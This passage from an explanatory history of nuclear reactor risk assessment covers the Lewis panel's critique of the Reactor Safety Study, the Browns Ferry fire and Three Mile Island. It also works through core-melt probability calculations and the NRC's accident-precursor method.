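In some cases the team had derived a probability distribution from only a few data points. Some of the data did not look log-normal, and some of the fitted curves had every point on the same side. The panel thought the choice of curve mattered little, changing a failure rate by a factor of two or three at most. It also defended the use of figures from other industries and of expert judgment, for which regulators later developed formal procedures. It argued that people who know a system well can judge its odds accurately, as in horse racing, where the final betting odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. But bettors see the results of thousands of races, and nobody had seen a reactor's pressure vessel rupture. The panel wanted the team to label judgments made without such experience and treat anything that depended on them with extra caution.

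The team did not always carry even the uncertainties it knew about through to the final result. The two control-rod models differed by a factor of a million, but once the team settled on 10^-9, it dropped that difference from the rest of the calculation. The panel found similar omissions in how the team treated containment failures and radiation's effects on health. In the earthquake calculation, the team estimated the chance of losing two safety systems but forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs, which is ten if there are five systems.

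The team had also "smoothed" its release categories by adding to each one 10% of the probability of its neighbors. A category with a probability of 10^-9 next to one with 10^-6 would rise to about 10^-7, almost all of it from the adjustment. Although the smoothing slightly raised the estimated risk, the panel called it "plain wrong" and said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk.

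Extending the results from two plants to 100 added uncertainty that the team had not estimated. Many boiling water reactors in 1975 lacked Peach Bottom's automatic pump shutdown, so a control rod failure at those plants would have been more likely to lead to a core melt.

Some readers also misunderstood the central estimate. It was a median, which the true value is as likely to exceed as to fall below, and they took it for a mean. The mean determines how many accidents to expect on average, and in a log-normal distribution it is always higher than the median. For an error factor f,

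mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(f)/1.645

Lewis and colleagues regarded this as a fault of presentation, since anyone who knows the median and the error factor can work out the mean. But the formula also shows that error bounds affect the risk itself. Here is the study's median of 5 × 10^-5 with three different error factors:

| Error factor | 90% range, per reactor-year | Mean |
|---|---|---|
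| 5 | 1 × 10^-5 to 2.5 × 10^-4 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^-6 to 5 × 10^-4 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 30 | 1.7 × 10^-6 to 1.5 × 10^-3 | 1 in 2,400 |

If the median was right but the true error factor was 30, the expected number of core melts was about five times what the team's bounds implied. The effect is more extreme for the control rods. If 10^-12 and 10^-6 are the ends of a 90% range, the mean is about 7 × 10^-6, which is above the upper end.

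### Why reviewers had not fixed it

Outside experts might have caught more of this before publication, but they had trouble following the calculations. The panel also found it hard to trace a subject through the report, which was nearly a foot thick, had eleven appendices and no index, and repeated some 30 pages on common-cause failure.

Reviewers also had little time. The Atomic Energy Commission (1974) sent out the draft for comment on August 20, and its own regulatory staff, who had set up a task force to review it, returned their comments on December 2. Few organizations had the resources for an adequate review, and many of the qualified people worked for the reactor industry. One company told the panel that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version.

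The team's replies to critics were often defensive. It had supported its method with a chart of 50 cases in which the calculated failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the observed one. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the successes were for simple devices such as meters and switches, where the answer depended on a single component whose failure rate was already known. Agreement on such devices is weak evidence that fault trees can predict the failure of a complicated system. When critics worried about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted level. The panel calculated from the study's own figures that it would be ten times that level.

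### The fire at Browns Ferry

The cable fire at Browns Ferry on March 22, 1975, cast doubt on whether the study had included every accident that mattered. Human error started the fire. The builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, and the fire disabled several supposedly independent safety systems.

The reactor shut down, but it still needed water to replace what the decay heat was boiling away. Seven of its eleven pressure-relief valves failed early on. After five and a half hours, the staff lost control of the other four and could no longer keep the pressure low. The only pump that could still add water belonged to the control-rod drives and was too small to keep up for long, but workers repaired the valves in time.

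Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had had one chance in 300 of leading to a core melt. The last four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and failed when the air ran out, but the team treated the time of their failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours. That gives a probability of 1 − e^-1, or 63%, that they would have failed sooner, when the water was boiling away faster. Lewis and colleagues observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of gas has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next. They refused to say whether one in 300 was too high or too low.

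One surprise does not prove a risk estimate wrong. A plant can fail in many improbable ways, and the chance that one of them will happen can be fairly high. A thousand sequences that each occur once in ten million reactor-years will together produce an accident every 10,000 reactor-years on average. The panel made the same point with the card game bridge, where any particular hand has one chance in 635 billion, yet every deal produces a hand that improbable. But the fire did expose a type of shared cause of failure that the team had dismissed. The panel was also unconvinced by the team's conclusion that earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk.

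No analysis can list every possible accident sequence, so the practical question is whether the missing ones matter. Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found one that large in the three years since the study, and some panel members concluded that the missing sequences would multiply the estimate by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The panel wanted the NRC to analyze precursors as they appeared.

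The study team had examined common-cause failures mainly in sequences that had already passed its screening, but a shared cause could make a discarded sequence much more likely. Component failure rates also don't account for mistakes in how designers put the components together. On the DC-10 airliner, for example, the hydraulic lines ran along a partition that buckled when a baggage door failed. Because of these gaps, the panel could not be sure that the trees were complete, so it recommended defending plants directly against the known sources of shared failure, such as fires, floods, earthquakes and large electrical faults.

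Frank von Hippel, a Princeton research scientist on the panel, disagreed with his colleagues about how much the method could achieve. In a footnote to the summary, he doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, so by the 3/T rule that limit was 1% a year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its calculation supported a figure that far below the limit. If von Hippel was right, event trees and fault trees could still find a plant's weak points, but they could not give much more assurance about the total risk than the operating record did.

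### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Thirty years later, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put a similar doubt in general form. A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Analysts usually report only P(X | A). Suppose they put it at one in a billion, there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total is

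10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

or 1,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change it.

One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The physicists who designed Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of at most 8 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

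The correction is much smaller when the calculated probability is not so tiny. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the Reactor Safety Study had left out something important, and that in this case the true frequency was one in 1,000. The combined estimate is

0.9 × (5 × 10^-5) + 0.1 × 10^-3 = 1.45 × 10^-4

which is about three times the study's figure and within its stated factor of 5. Under the same assumptions, the figure of 10^-16 that the AEC's contractor produced in the 1960s would become 10^-4, a trillion times higher. The argument is therefore devastating for the early estimates, but it could leave the 1975 estimate roughly where it was.

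Its weakest part is P(X | not A), which is usually a guess. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Physicists had argued that a particle collider at Brookhaven could not destroy the Earth, partly because natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions and the Earth has survived them. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. But when they corrected the argument, they put the risk below 10^-12 a year, lower than the bound of 2 × 10^-9 from an influential earlier analysis. For reactors, the operating record also limits the guess. If the record ruled out a core-melt frequency above 1% a year, a 10% chance that the study was flawed could add at most 0.1 × 0.01, or one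 in 1,000 a year, to the estimate.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If each then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the two may share a mistaken assumption, in which case the second adds as little protection as a spare pump that fails for the same reason as the first.

Critics have said that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that some very small probabilities are trustworthy, such as the odds in a lottery. They add that even if their own method has a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in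 ten million.

The argument is strongest when the claimed probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The overall probability can be that low only if the chance that the physics is wrong and a disaster follows is also below 10^-40, and no one can be that sure of a theory.

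Uncertainty can also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This reply is much weaker for an estimate of one in 20,000, because the true frequency of core melts could easily have been lower.

### What the NRC withdrew

The nuclear industry argued that it was. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, had reviewed the study in 1975 and later compared its findings with the panel's. EPRI agreed with most of the criticism and gave numerical estimates, which the panel had declined to do. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bounds 13 times too narrow. At worst, EPRI thought, the results were too low by a factor of less than 4. Applied to one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, these factors give a most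 likely value of one in 240,000 and a worst case of about one in 5,000.

So even the industry thought the team had greatly overstated its precision. The industry's claim that the risk was lower deserves more caution, because the utilities had an interest in a low number. The study's risk estimate could also have been too low by more than a factor of 4 if the team had missed a large group of accidents, and the panel had been unable to rule that out.

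The NRC accepted the panel's findings on January 18, 1979. In a policy statement that the agency's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, which compared the risks of reactors with those of meteorites and air crashes. They also said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The agency would now send out copies of the study only with the panel's report and the new statement attached, and its staff had to check which past decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

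Both sides read more into this than the NRC had said. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report five days later, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety, said the claim that reactors were proven safe had been "demolished". John Taylor, who ran the reactor division at Westinghouse, answered that the industry had never based its safety standards on the study. They also disagreed about Browns Ferry. Kendall emphasized that the plant had lost its backup systems, while Taylor emphasized that no one had died despite the loss of many of them.

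The commissioners nevertheless said that they supported wider use of PRA in regulation, and Hendrie enclosed the rules they had given the staff. The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, as long as they took account of the panel's criticisms, but the probabilities could not be the main basis for a decision. The staff could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate.

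The panel also thought the NRC had made too little use of the study for ranking risks. Lewis and colleagues found that neither the agency's researchers nor its regulators had given enough priority to small leaks, ordinary shutdowns and human error. The commissioners now told the staff to pay special attention to using risk assessment when setting priorities for research and inspection, and asked for detailed procedures for its use by June 30, 1979.

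## What did Three Mile Island show about the study?

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the study's overall risk estimate, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within four hours the core was wrecked. President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission published its findings in *The Need for Change* (1979). The NRC hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead a separate inquiry, which published *Three Mile Island* (1980).

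### The accident as an event tree

Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. When the steam generators lost their water supply, the heat from the core had nowhere to go and the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as its designers intended. What followed can be set out as the branches of an event tree:

| Safety function | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction | The control rods dropped in after about eight seconds | Worked |
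| Send backup water to the steam generators | The pumps started, but closed valves blocked the water for eight minutes | Failed, then recovered |
| Close the relief valve | It stuck open, and nobody closed the valve behind it for over two hours | Failed |
| Inject emergency water into the reactor | The pumps started automatically, and operators cut the flow back within minutes | Worked, then defeated |
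| Contain the radioactivity | The building held, though some radioactive gas escaped | Largely worked |

The backup pumps were blocked by an embarrassing mistake: somebody had probably left the valves closed after a test two days before. But Kemeny's commission concluded that the eight minutes without water from these pumps made no significant difference to the outcome, except by distracting the operators. The stuck relief valve mattered far more, because it was a small leak through which the reactor was losing water.

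The operators did not know about the leak. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, and they took this to mean the valve was shut. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but they attributed that to minor leakage that had been going on for weeks.

The operators cut back the emergency water because they thought the reactor had too much of it. They judged the amount from a gauge on the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. They had learned in training never to let this tank fill up, because without the cushion a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. Steam was escaping through the relief valve at the top of the tank, so water rose in the tank while the water around the core was starting to boil. The gauge therefore read high even though the reactor was losing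 water, and no instrument measured the water level in the core.

After more than an hour, the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water, and the operators shut them down too. The top of the core was soon uncovered. Kemeny's commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been minor. It expected the radiation that escaped to cause either no cancers or too few to detect.

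### What the study had foreseen

The small leaks, ordinary shutdowns and human errors that Rasmussen's team had ranked high all played a part at Three Mile Island. The team's trees for Surry included a branch for a relief valve that opened and failed to close. But as Bartel points out, the trees had no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps they needed. The sequences at the two plants are not directly comparable, though, because Westinghouse built Surry's reactor and Babcock & Wilcox built Three Mile Island's, which had a different steam generator design.

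The team had mostly modeled errors of omission, in which operators fail to do something, such as switching the pumps to recirculation in time. At Three Mile Island the operators committed an error of commission, an action that made things worse. Errors of commission are much harder to include in a tree. An analyst can read the emergency procedures and list every step that someone might skip, but there is no such list of the wrong things people might do when they misunderstand what is happening.

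Leaving out operator errors like these can make the estimated frequency of a melt much too low. In the earlier example of a small leak, the injection system failed 0.11% of the time and the frequency of a melt was 6.1 × 10^-6 per reactor-year. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that in one leak out of 20 the operators also misread the plant and turn off the pumps. Injection then fails 5.1% of the time, and the frequency of a melt rises about ninefold, to 5.6 × 10^-5 per reactor-year. Adding more pumps would not prevent this, because the operators' misunderstanding is a common cause that disables all of them.

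Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's panel and later directed the NRC's research, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. Bartel quotes this judgment but also writes, in the same booklet, that the study did not identify the sequence at Three Mile Island. Both can be true, depending on how finely one divides up the accidents. The study's trees included "a small leak, followed by loss of emergency cooling." But no one could have learned from that description that the indicator light needed fixing or the operators needed retraining, and the sequence's calculated frequency was too low if the calculation left out one of the main ways to lose emergency cooling.

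### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same thing had happened once before, on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, a relief valve opened and stuck open, the pressurizer gauge rose, and the operators cut off the emergency water. After about 20 minutes they realized that the valve was open and closed off the leak. The reactor was new and had been running at only 9% of full power, so there was little decay heat and the core was unharmed.

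In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. He asked the company to tell its customers not to turn off the emergency pumps too early. The company's customer service staff worried that following this advice might fill the system completely with water, which operators had learned to avoid. They asked other engineers to settle the question, but it was still open when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's memorandum.

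The NRC had also investigated Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and one of its inspectors, James Creswell, kept pressing his concerns about the plant. He got a meeting with two of the commissioners six days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Kemeny's commission found that the agency had no systematic way to work out what incidents at one plant implied about others. The operators at Three Mile Island had never heard about the Davis-Besse crew's mistake when they made the same one.

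The stuck valve also had precedents. Kemeny's commission counted nine earlier cases of relief valves sticking open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. It put the operating experience of all American nuclear power plants at a little over 400 reactor-years, so even averaged over the whole fleet, a valve had stuck open about once every 44 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one small pipe leak every 1,000 reactor-years. Babcock & Wilcox plants were a minority of the fleet, so their own rate of stuck valves was higher still, and a stuck valve there was a much likelier source of a small leak than a broken pipe. Anyone who had collected the reports could have worked this out before 1979 without a fault tree.

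### How surprising was it?

At the study's core-melt frequency of 5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, 400 reactor-years should produce 0.02 core melts. The chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−0.02) ≈ 2%

or one in 50. At the study's upper bound of 3 × 10^-4, it is 11%. If the study was right, then, the accident was bad luck, though not so unlikely that one would have to reject the estimate.

Kemeny's commission, by contrast, said that going by the study, people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within those 400 reactor-years. This makes sense only if "an accident like Three Mile Island" means a small leak, not a ruined core. At one leak per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one leak in 400 reactor-years is 33%, and given the record of stuck valves, one was close to certain. But on the study's figures, very few small leaks would destroy a core.

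One could also estimate the frequency from the accident alone. One event in 400 reactor-years is 2.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year, 50 times the study's figure. But a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. The record fits frequencies from 1.3 × 10^-4 to 1.2 × 10^-2. Below that range, the chance of seeing any accident would be less than 5%, and above it, the chance of seeing no more than one would be less than 5%. The study's central estimate is below this range, but its upper bound is inside it. People also did this calculation just after an accident, which makes the rate look high. A day before the accident, the record contained none, and the 3/T rule would have shown only that the frequency was probably below 7.5 × 10^-3.

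How far the accident should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Take the reader from the previous section who gave a 10% chance that the study had left out something important and that the true frequency was one in 1,000. An accident within 400 reactor-years has a 33% chance of happening if that is so, and a 2% chance if the study is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study was badly wrong is now

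(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 65%

and this reader's estimate of the frequency rises from 1.45 × 10^-4 to about 6.7 × 10^-4, or one in 1,500. A reader who had given the study's critics only a 1% chance of being right would now give them 14%. So the accident was real evidence against the number, but two reasonable people could still disagree about it afterwards.

These calculations also count the accident as a core melt, which is doubtful because the study used that term for a complete melt that broke out of the vessel. Rogovin's inquiry thought the reactor had stopped short of this. It estimated that if nobody had closed off the leak, much of the fuel would have started to melt within another 30 to 60 minutes. When workers were able to look inside in the 1980s, they found that about half of the core had in fact melted. Some 20 tons of it had run down to the bottom of the vessel,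 but the vessel had held.

The accident therefore certainly involved core damage, but the study had no category for this kind of partial melt. Core damage includes accidents that stop before a full melt, so it must happen at least as often as the study's core melt, and perhaps much more often. This makes one case of core damage less surprising than the 2% implies, but nobody could say how much less, because the team had not estimated how often a damaged core would be kept from melting fully.

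Bartel credits the study with predicting that the plant would contain the damage. That is fair up to a point, and many of the industry's opponents had assumed that any melt would be a catastrophe. But the molten fuel never left the vessel at Three Mile Island, so the accident gave little information about how a containment would withstand molten fuel attacking it from below, which the team had considered the most likely form of attack at Surry.

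### Why the accident revived the method

Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power, restored support for a method the NRC had just publicly criticized. It did so mainly by discrediting the alternative, the list of design-basis accidents, even more. For each accident on the list, designers assumed that one important piece of equipment would fail as well. Three Mile Island combined several equipment failures with a mistake by the operators, none of them remarkable on its own. The list did not cover such combinations, which event trees are designed to find.

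The study's rankings had also held up much better than its estimate of total risk. Lewis's panel had already complained that the NRC was neglecting the rankings, and Rogovin's inquiry urged the agency to rely much more on quantitative risk analysis when reviewing plant designs.

Saul Levine had been trying to fill the study's gaps since the mid-1970s, and after the accident he got the chance. According to Bartel, most of the new studies began within about two months of the January statement, because of Three Mile Island. Sandia National Laboratories studied human error and fires, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied earthquakes. Lewis's panel had identified all three as weak points. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann at Sandia produced a handbook that broke operators' tasks into steps and gave an error probability for each. It was most useful for errors of omission, and analysts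 still had no good way to predict whether a crew would misunderstand the plant.

Analysts also began to study individual plants instead of using two to represent 100. The NRC was particularly concerned about Zion, north of Chicago, and Indian Point, north of New York City, because so many people lived nearby. Their owners commissioned full risk assessments from a team that included John Garrick's firm. Garrick had drawn one of the first detailed fault trees of a reactor for his doctoral thesis in the 1960s. The assessments, finished in the early 1980s, included fires, earthquakes and high winds, which the 1975 study had mostly judged unimportant. At Indian Point, these hazards were among the largest contributors to the risk, which supports the doubts of Lewis's panel.

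Utilities took part for their own reasons. An accident that hurt almost nobody had destroyed a new and very expensive plant, and a risk assessment might show that some regulations were unnecessary. In 1981 the industry started a program on severe accidents, hoping to head off new rules. Three years later the program concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated. The utilities had paid for this conclusion and wanted it, as with the industry's review of the Reactor Safety Study. German researchers studying the Biblis plant had less at stake in the American argument. They used similar methods and got results close to Rasmussen's, but their study shared many of the same assumptions, so it was only a partial check.

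The failure to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse needed a different remedy, because calculations couldn't help if nobody read the incident reports. The utilities set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, whose staff helped the EPRI Journal (1980) prepare a special issue on the accident and the safety improvements that followed. The NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to look for patterns in incidents across all plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson. As an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, he had warned before the accident that the pressurizer gauge in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor could mislead operators during a small leak.

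## How is a near miss turned into a core-damage frequency?

The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse damaged nothing, but it followed much of the same sequence of events as the later accident at Three Mile Island. Counting only accidents would leave that information out. Engineers call such an incident a precursor, meaning a real event that would have led to core damage if certain further failures had occurred. If they can calculate the probability of those failures, they can count the precursor as that fraction of an accident and add up the fractions across all plants.

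Lewis's panel advised the NRC in 1978 to analyze precursors. The Accident Sequence Precursor program began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in June 1979, eleven weeks after Three Mile Island, and the NRC still runs it. For each event, analysts calculate a conditional core-damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the precursor would have ended in core damage. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, by two contractors, Minarick and Kukielka (1982), gave the first results, for the years 1969 to 1979.

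### Where the reports come from

Such a program depends on reports of events in which nobody was hurt, and companies have little reason to publicize those. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considered the nuclear industry uniquely well placed to start one because plants were already legally required to report the data. They must tell the NRC whenever they depart from the terms of their license or a safety function fails or degrades. These licensee event reports follow a standard format and detailed guidelines, and NRC staff question anything unclear. Every plant also has resident NRC inspectors who would readily notice an unreported failure, and the penalties for not reporting can be severe. Sattison concluded that compliance was "virtually absolute".

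The analysts also need risk models with a suitable level of detail. Sattison explained that there is too little operating data to support a fully detailed model of a single plant, and that a model treating all plants alike gives little insight.

A plant can follow the reporting rules and still leave out important details. The first study did not rank the 1977 Davis-Besse incident as significant, although the operators there had made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island. According to the minutes (ACRS 1983), Minarick told the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in February 1983 that the plant's report had given too little detail about how the emergency water was cut back. Plants also differed in what they had to report, because the requirements depended on the wording of each plant's license.

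### From a report to a probability

The first study's analysts screened summaries of about 19,400 reports, examined 529 reports in detail, and kept 169 as precursors. An event qualified if a safety function had failed completely, if two or more had degraded, or if it was an unusual initiating event, such as a total loss of outside power. Much of the selection was a matter of judgment. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the summaries, they found four precursors they had missed, and estimated that they had caught 83% of the total.

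They then placed each precursor on an event tree. They had standard trees for four initiating events: a loss of the main water supply to the steam generators or reactor, a loss of outside power, a small leak, and a broken steam pipe. Events that did not fit got trees of their own. To calculate the CCDP, the analysts filled in the branches according to what had happened:

- If a safety function failed in the real event, it counts as failed, apart from the chance that the crew could have restored it in time.
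- If a function worked, or nobody needed it, it gets its ordinary failure probability, because it might have failed on another day.
- The CCDP is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

The allowance for recovery is the most subjective part. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, the sequel covering 1980 and 1981, sorted failures into four classes:

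| Could the crew have restored the function in time? | Chance of failing to do so |
|---|---|
| Apparently not | 0.58 |
| Yes, but only at the equipment itself | 0.34 |
| Yes, from the control room, though not by routine | 0.12 |
| Yes, routinely from the control room | 0.04 |

These numbers came from engineering judgment. The ordinary failure probabilities came mostly from the event reports themselves. For example, pressurized water reactors have auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators when the main pumps stop. Between 1969 and 1981 this backup failed completely eight times in 288 reactor-years. After weighting each failure by the chance that the crew could not have fixed it, Cottrell and colleagues counted 2.14 failures. They estimated that tests and real events had called on the system about 7,862 times, so its failure probability was

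2.14 / 7,862 ≈ 2.7 × 10^-4

In most of the eight failures, a single cause disabled several pumps at once. At one plant nobody had installed the fuses for the automatic start, at two others the strainers on the suction pipes had clogged, and at Three Mile Island the valves were closed. Without the allowance for recovery, the system failed about once in 1,000 attempts, far more often than it would have if the pumps had failed independently. The event reports therefore provided a direct measure of common-cause failure, which Rasmussen's team had lacked for its control rods.

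When only one of two redundant parts had failed, the analysts used the beta factor to allow for a shared cause. The chance that the second part fails once the first has failed is

β + (1 − β)p

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, this comes to 0.109. If one pump is found broken, the other is about eleven times as likely as usual to fail.

### A loss of outside power

Cottrell and colleagues illustrated the method with a pressurized water reactor that lost its outside power. The turbine had shut down while the transformer that should have brought in power from the grid was disconnected. The crew had a 0.34 chance of failing to restore the supply in time. The plant's emergency generators worked, so Cottrell and colleagues used the generators' ordinary failure probability of 3.6 × 10^-4. They gave auxiliary feedwater a failure probability of 2.7 × 10^-4, rising to 0.12 if the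 generators failed.

| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generators work, auxiliary feedwater fails | 0.34 × (2.7 × 10^-4) × 1 | 9.2 × 10^-5 |
| Generators fail, auxiliary feedwater also fails | 0.34 × (3.6 × 10^-4) × 0.12 | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
| Relief valve sticks open, then other failures follow | three small paths added together | 1.4 × 10^-7 |

The CCDP is the total, 1.1 × 10^-4, or roughly one chance in 9,000 of core damage.

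The factor of 1 in the first row is the chance that the last line of defense would fail. Operators could in principle have cooled the core with the emergency injection pumps, but before Three Mile Island they had no procedure for this after losing auxiliary feedwater. If they had had a procedure that failed 34% of the time, the figure for the first path would have fallen to 3.1 × 10^-5 and the total to 4.6 × 10^-5, less than half the original total. The calculation can therefore identify an inexpensive improvement even when the event itself caused no harm.

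### Equipment found broken

Sometimes a test or repair reveals that a safety system would not have worked, although nothing had happened that required it. There is no initiating event to start from, so the analysts ask how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. The NRC calls this the increase in core-damage probability, or ΔCDP. For one type of initiating event with frequency λ, and a fault lasting a time t,

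ΔCDP ≈ λ × t × (P₁ − P₀)

where P₁ is the chance that the initiating event leads to core damage with the equipment broken, and P₀ is the chance with it in its normal state.

In the second example from Cottrell and colleagues, the circuits that should have detected a loss of voltage and brought in emergency power were out of action for 7.5 hours. Losses of outside power that crews could not quickly reverse happened 0.0275 times per reactor-year, so the chance of one in those hours was

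0.0275 × 7.5 / 8,760 ≈ 2.4 × 10^-5

For core damage to follow, the plant's turbine would have had to stop supplying the plant with power (probability 0.75), the crew to fail to restore emergency power (0.34), and auxiliary feedwater to fail (0.12). Multiplying everything gives 7.2 × 10^-7. Subtracting the risk the plant would have run in those hours anyway, 2.4 × 10^-9, barely changes the result.

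If the same fault had lasted 30 days, the result would have been 96 times higher, at 6.9 × 10^-5. The duration is often uncertain, because a test shows that a part is broken but not when it broke. Without better information, the analysts assumed the fault had been there for half the time since the last test, as the NRC's staff had done for the relays at Kahl.

Since its analysis of the 1987 events, the program has used 10^-6 as a threshold for precursors. The loss of outside power would meet it, but the 7.5-hour fault would not. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the threshold can be higher for events in which the reactor shuts down, to keep the list from filling with routine shutdowns. If a shutdown coincides with broken equipment, analysts calculate both measures and use the larger. The NRC classifies an event at 10^-3 or more as a significant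 precursor and reports it to Congress.

### The first estimate for the whole fleet

To estimate the core-damage frequency for all plants together, the analysts added up the CCDPs and divided by the operating experience:

core-damage frequency ≈ (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + CCDP₃ + …) / T

where T is the number of reactor-years. For 1969 to 1979 they had 52 significant precursors and 432 reactor-years. The sum came to about 1.9 accidents, which gave 4.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. Minarick and Kukielka published a range of 1.7 × 10^-3 to 4.5 × 10^-3, between 34 and 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts.

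Part of this gap comes from how the program defined severe core damage. It counted an accident as severe core damage once the plant lacked the minimum equipment needed to cool the core, even though the core might have survived with partial cooling or been damaged without fully melting. Many of the failure rates and initiating-event frequencies used in the two calculations agreed within a factor of ten. Much of the gap came from a few events in which a lot had gone wrong at once.

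The three largest were the accident at Three Mile Island, the fire at Browns Ferry, and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California. At Rancho Seco, some instruments lost power and the steam generators lost their main water supply. False readings showed enough water in the generators, so the operators were slow to open the backup valves, and one generator boiled dry.

The NRC still publishes the CCDPs of all significant precursors. Its current list has 41 from 1969 to 1979, not counting Three Mile Island, and they come close to reproducing the original total:

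| Event | CCDP | Contribution per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 2.3 × 10^-3 |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 10^-3 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 10^-3 |
| The other 39 events | 0.3 in total | 0.7 × 10^-3 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.6 × 10^-3 |

Three Mile Island makes up half of the estimate, so adding the precursors only doubles the figure that comes from counting accidents. The lower end of the published range, 1.7 × 10^-3, implies 0.7 accidents in 432 reactor-years, fewer than the one that had happened.

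The precursors do add some information, because the list still gives 2.3 × 10^-3 without Three Mile Island. Someone who had analyzed the earlier events this way before March 1979 would have had good reason to doubt the Reactor Safety Study's figure. But 70% of the 2.3 × 10^-3 comes from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, and the value for Browns Ferry is highly uncertain. The precursor program's 0.4 is 120 times the one in 300 that Rasmussen's team had calculated for a core melt, and the difference between a core melt and core damage probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

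The preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report acknowledged that, by a simplified calculation, their estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. In July 1982 Novak, an NRC licensing official, sent the study's summary to the appeal board handling Rancho Seco's license. The covering memorandum, *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, stated that the study was a contractor's assessment of past risk and not the agency's position. It added that changes the NRC had since required should deal with about 85% of the risk. The three largest events in the table above contribute the same share.

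### The industry's recalculation

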